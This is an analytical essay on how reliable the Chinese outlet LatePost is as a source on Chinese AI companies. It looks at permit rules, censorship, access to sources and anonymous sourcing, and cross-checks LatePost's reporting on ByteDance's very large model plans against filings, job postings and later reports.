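Since June 2017, anyone who provides news online to the Chinese public has needed a news permit. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Regulations on Internet-based News Information Services* (2017) defines news as reports and comments on social emergencies and on public affairs such as politics, the economy, military matters and foreign relations. WeChat's *Policy and Regulation Basis* quotes a rule that applies the same requirement to Official Accounts.

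Private companies cannot simply apply for a permit. Caixin Global's *China Tightens Rules for Online News Outlets* (2017) reported that new rules banned private and foreign companies from producing and spreading news online, as earlier rules had already done for print.

The definition is vague about how much business reporting it covers. A story about the state of the Chinese chip industry is probably news about the economy, but one about who runs a team at ByteDance may not be. Commercial outlets publish such stories on WeChat every day, so the authorities evidently tolerate many of them, but the vague definition leaves officials free to become less tolerant.

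Public sources do not show whether LatePost has a permit. Its chief editor, Huang Junjie, did not mention one to Telum Media, and *Caijing* magazine's minority stake in LatePost doesn't settle the question.

A permit would place LatePost's staff under the internet regulator's rules for licensed outlets, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网新闻信息服务单位内容管理从业人员管理办法* (2019), which require staff to keep to the "correct political direction", check their sources and refuse payment for news. Outlets without a permit must still follow the rules for Official Accounts, set out in DigiChina's *Internet User Public Account Information Service Management Regulations*. These rules make publishers responsible for obeying state rules on news and require platforms to supervise them. On WeChat, the supervisor is Tencent, one of the companies LatePost covers.

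Searches found no documented case of a LatePost article being deleted or altered after publication. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a deletion is hard to prove unless someone saved a copy. For *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, Ng (2015) downloaded more than 36,000 posts from Official Accounts and tracked which ones WeChat deleted. Nobody seems to have done this for LatePost, and it would still miss stories that editors dropped before publication.

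Tencent can also remove a whole account. In early 2020 it deleted its own commentary account, Dajia, along with tens of thousands of articles published over seven years. According to Global Voices' *Chinese censorship demonstrates it can afford the cost* (2020), many readers blamed the deletion on the account's last article, which said the Chinese people were paying for "the death of media" in the Wuhan epidemic. If Tencent deleted LatePost's account, links from English translations to the Chinese originals would stop working.

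### Which AI subjects probably get little coverage

36Kr cut passages on regulation, birth rates and American security fears from Zilan Qian's essay on AI companions. The cuts give some idea of what worries editors at a Chinese business outlet. In ChinaTalk's guide, Qian adds that the Chinese version still mentioned the stigma attached to "leftover women", a label for unmarried women, but left out the government's part in creating that stigma.

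These cuts are evidence about the environment in which LatePost works. They don't show that LatePost makes similar ones.

Writers also avoid trouble by approaching a subject indirectly. Zhang Zhiqi, a former editor at the online outlet Jiemian, gives an example in *Using Podcasts to Speak a New Language*, an interview published by Fang. An article might discuss America or Japan at length and mention China only at the end. Zhang also found more freedom in podcasting, because platforms could scan text instantly but took longer to scan audio.

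LatePost's podcast may have had the same advantage, though the advantage is probably smaller now that software transcribes speech cheaply. It did not protect Zhang's first podcast, which lost its account in February 2020 after an episode about the epidemic.

LatePost probably publishes little about the state's role in AI. Subjects it may leave out include military and police use of companies' models, official pressure on founders, chip smuggling, and developers' efforts to keep chatbots away from forbidden topics. This is an inference from the rules and from other outlets, and its limits are uncertain. Chips as such are clearly not off limits, since LatePost reported ByteDance's large Nvidia orders in 2023. But the absence of a LatePost story about an AI laboratory's work for the army is almost no evidence about whether that work exists.

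Other Chinese media may not fill the gap. China Media Project's *How China's Press Abandoned Its Readers* (2026) describes a WeChat essay, written as several newspapers announced they were closing, arguing that the Chinese press had given up journalism altogether. If there are fewer working reporters, there would also be fewer people able to contradict LatePost when it is wrong.

The rules give less reason to doubt what LatePost does publish about companies. Its August report, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (Chen and Gao, 2026), contains plenty of bad news about ByteDance, one of China's largest companies. The language model that ByteDance's AI division, Seed, released in February had made little impression on the market. Use of the company's Doubao models in June was more than a quarter below its target.

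### Income and access

The companies LatePost covers are also the obvious candidates to advertise with it and sponsor its events, and an investor in LatePost might own shares in some of them. None of this shows that anyone has influenced a story, and little is public about LatePost's income beyond Huang's remark that it is hard to make money on WeChat.

Huang told Telum Media that every story is well edited and that the daily news service aims to be "clear, efficient and trustworthy". He did not explain how LatePost separates advertising from reporting, how many sources an exclusive needs or how it corrects mistakes. LatePost may well have rules on all of these, but readers abroad can't judge them.

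The need to keep access to sources probably influences LatePost's coverage more than advertising does. A reporter who has spent years getting to know people at ByteDance will want them to keep talking, and a founder who dislikes one interview can give the next to a rival outlet.

Parts of the August report would have suited ByteDance's management. Chen and Gao describe a meeting at which its founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed's staff not to worry too much and said he could accept weaker models for a while. Employees and potential recruits might find that encouraging. But the article also reports missed targets, which would not have suited the company, so the article's sources were probably not all passing on an official message.

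Zhang also told the staff that he opposed distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. He thought it could bring a company close to its rivals but rarely past them. The reporters learned that he had said this, but they did not establish that he was right or that nobody at ByteDance distils. Confirming that nobody does would take an engineer's account or the training records.

The same caution applies when a founder speaks on the record. LatePost's interview with Kai-Fu Lee is excellent evidence that he promised in January 2025 that 01.AI would continue pre-training, but much weaker evidence that the company did so.

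### What unnamed sources leave out

The most important claim in the August report has the vaguest sourcing. Chen and Gao wrote only that LatePost had "exclusively learned" of ByteDance's discussions about a very large model, though one person close to Seed said the plan was "like a gamble". They cited several people close to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, for the smaller point that video and image models account for more than half of Doubao's use.

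A reader cannot tell whether the main source sat in the meetings, saw a document or repeated office gossip, or why the source talked. Someone who works in AI in Beijing may be able to ask a friend at ByteDance, but few analysts abroad can.

Western scoops have the same weakness. The *Financial Times* report on the same model relied on three unnamed people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) describes them as "people with knowledge of the matter". Three sources are better than an unstated number, but all three could have heard the figure from the same colleague.

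Outlets also repeat one another's reporting. LatePost credits The Information for Zhang's remark that ByteDance would not distil even if it fell behind Chinese rivals for a time, so the two outlets count as one source for that remark.

### What has emerged about ByteDance's model

On 6 August 2026, LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. The largest model a Chinese company had released by then, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion. LatePost warned that the plan was at an early stage and that ByteDance might never release the model.

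The *Financial Times* went further the next day, reporting that ByteDance had already begun pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). Pre-training usually takes three to six months, and the model's exact size would be settled later.

The two reported sizes are compatible, since a model with 8 trillion parameters would fit both. The reports are harder to reconcile on whether ByteDance was discussing the model or training it, but their sources may have meant different things by "training". Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that AI companies run many experiments at different scales before the final run. One ByteDance employee could have called these experiments the start of pre-training while another thought the plan was still under discussion.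 The undecided size fits this explanation, because a company normally fixes a model's size before the final run.

ByteDance had not responded when 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) compared the two reports that night. The article's headline gives the model's size as 1 billion parameters instead of 10 trillion because it omits the character 万 (ten thousand). A machine translation would repeat the mistake.

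Some of what LatePost reported soon happened. It had written that Seed was reorganising for the new model, and that Xiang Liang, the head of Seed's foundation team, and Shen Ke, who ran pre-training data, would lead work on the model. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported that the reorganisation was complete and that one of the four new departments was for pre-training data. The reorganisation is a better test of LatePost's sources than a general prediction that ByteDance would build something bigger, which anyone could have made.

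*事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (Wang, 2026) reproduces a speech that Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training ByteDance's large models, gave at a scholarship ceremony in December. Zhu said ByteDance was concentrating its resources so that Seed's next base model could have more parameters. He also said the company had decided against distillation after an internal discussion. LatePost had reported in August that Seed had argued fiercely over distillation and that senior managers opposed it.

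Zhu gave no parameter count. A 4-trillion-parameter model would be larger than any that Chinese companies had released by August, but smaller than the one LatePost described. Lü (2026) reports the same remarks in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*, for the business outlet Yicai, so that article is not separate confirmation.

The lack of a finished model in early December doesn't count against either report. On the *Financial Times*'s timetable, pre-training could last until February 2027. Zhu said larger models are only worthwhile with much more high-quality data, and Zhang had already told staff that Seed had too little, according to TMTPost's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, published in November.

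### Other claims from the August report

LatePost also reported that Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video model, has 200 billion parameters. TMTPost later described a team dinner in late 2025 at which Zeng Yan, who led the model's pre-training, argued for at least 200 billion while some colleagues wanted to try 100 billion first. Seed's formal review approved her plan. TMTPost's article cites LatePost on other points and may have taken the number from it, but LatePost's report does not mention the dinner, so TMTPost probably had its own sources.

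In August, LatePost reported that growth in Seedance's revenue had slowed since the second quarter. In November, TMTPost cited reports that overseas customers now provided half of that revenue and that overseas sales had grown almost fivefold in six months. Even if sales in China had stayed flat, total revenue would have risen by about two-thirds over those six months. Both accounts can be true because they cover different months, but an analyst still relying on LatePost's report in December would have had an outdated picture of the business.

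These checks provide very little evidence about LatePost's error rate. An outlet that got half its exclusives wrong would still get three in a row right one time in eight. The claims also come from one article about one company, so they may all depend on the same few well-placed people. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to list every LatePost exclusive about AI companies from one year, including the dull ones, and check each one a year or two later.

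### What filings and job postings can check

Listed companies are easier to check. Before they sold shares in Hong Kong, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai in English) had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, used those disclosures to compare the two companies with OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June.

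Analysts can use numbers like these to spot implausible claims in news reports. For example, an unnamed source who said MiniMax spent $200 million on computing to train one model that year would almost certainly be wrong, because the company's entire research budget for computing was smaller.

The filings are much less useful for working out the cost of a particular model. Denain and Wu had to estimate that from the likely price of chips and how efficiently the companies used them. They put final training runs at about 23 per cent of MiniMax's spending and 12 per cent of Z.ai's, with wide margins of error. Z.ai's total also leaves out hardware that the company owns, so a higher figure in LatePost would not necessarily contradict it.

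ByteDance is private and publishes no such documents, so LatePost's figure of about 15 billion yuan (some $2.1 billion) for Volcano Engine's 2025 revenue is both useful and hard to check.

Job postings are available for private companies too. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers advertisements from ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. One ByteDance job involved making models run faster on Nvidia chips, and for another, applicants who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon had priority. DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

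These advertisements are largely independent of what insiders tell LatePost, because companies write them to attract engineers. If LatePost reported that ByteDance was moving work to Chinese chips, the second advertisement would support it. Zhu later gave more direct evidence by disclosing in a speech that ByteDance had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

The job postings don't show how many chips a company has or how it divides them between projects. Wu and colleagues also found nothing in them about renting computing power abroad, a practice that matters for export controls. Analysts can't use the postings to estimate the size of ByteDance's next model either, because an advertisement for a training engineer would look much the same whether the model had 5 trillion parameters or 10 trillion.
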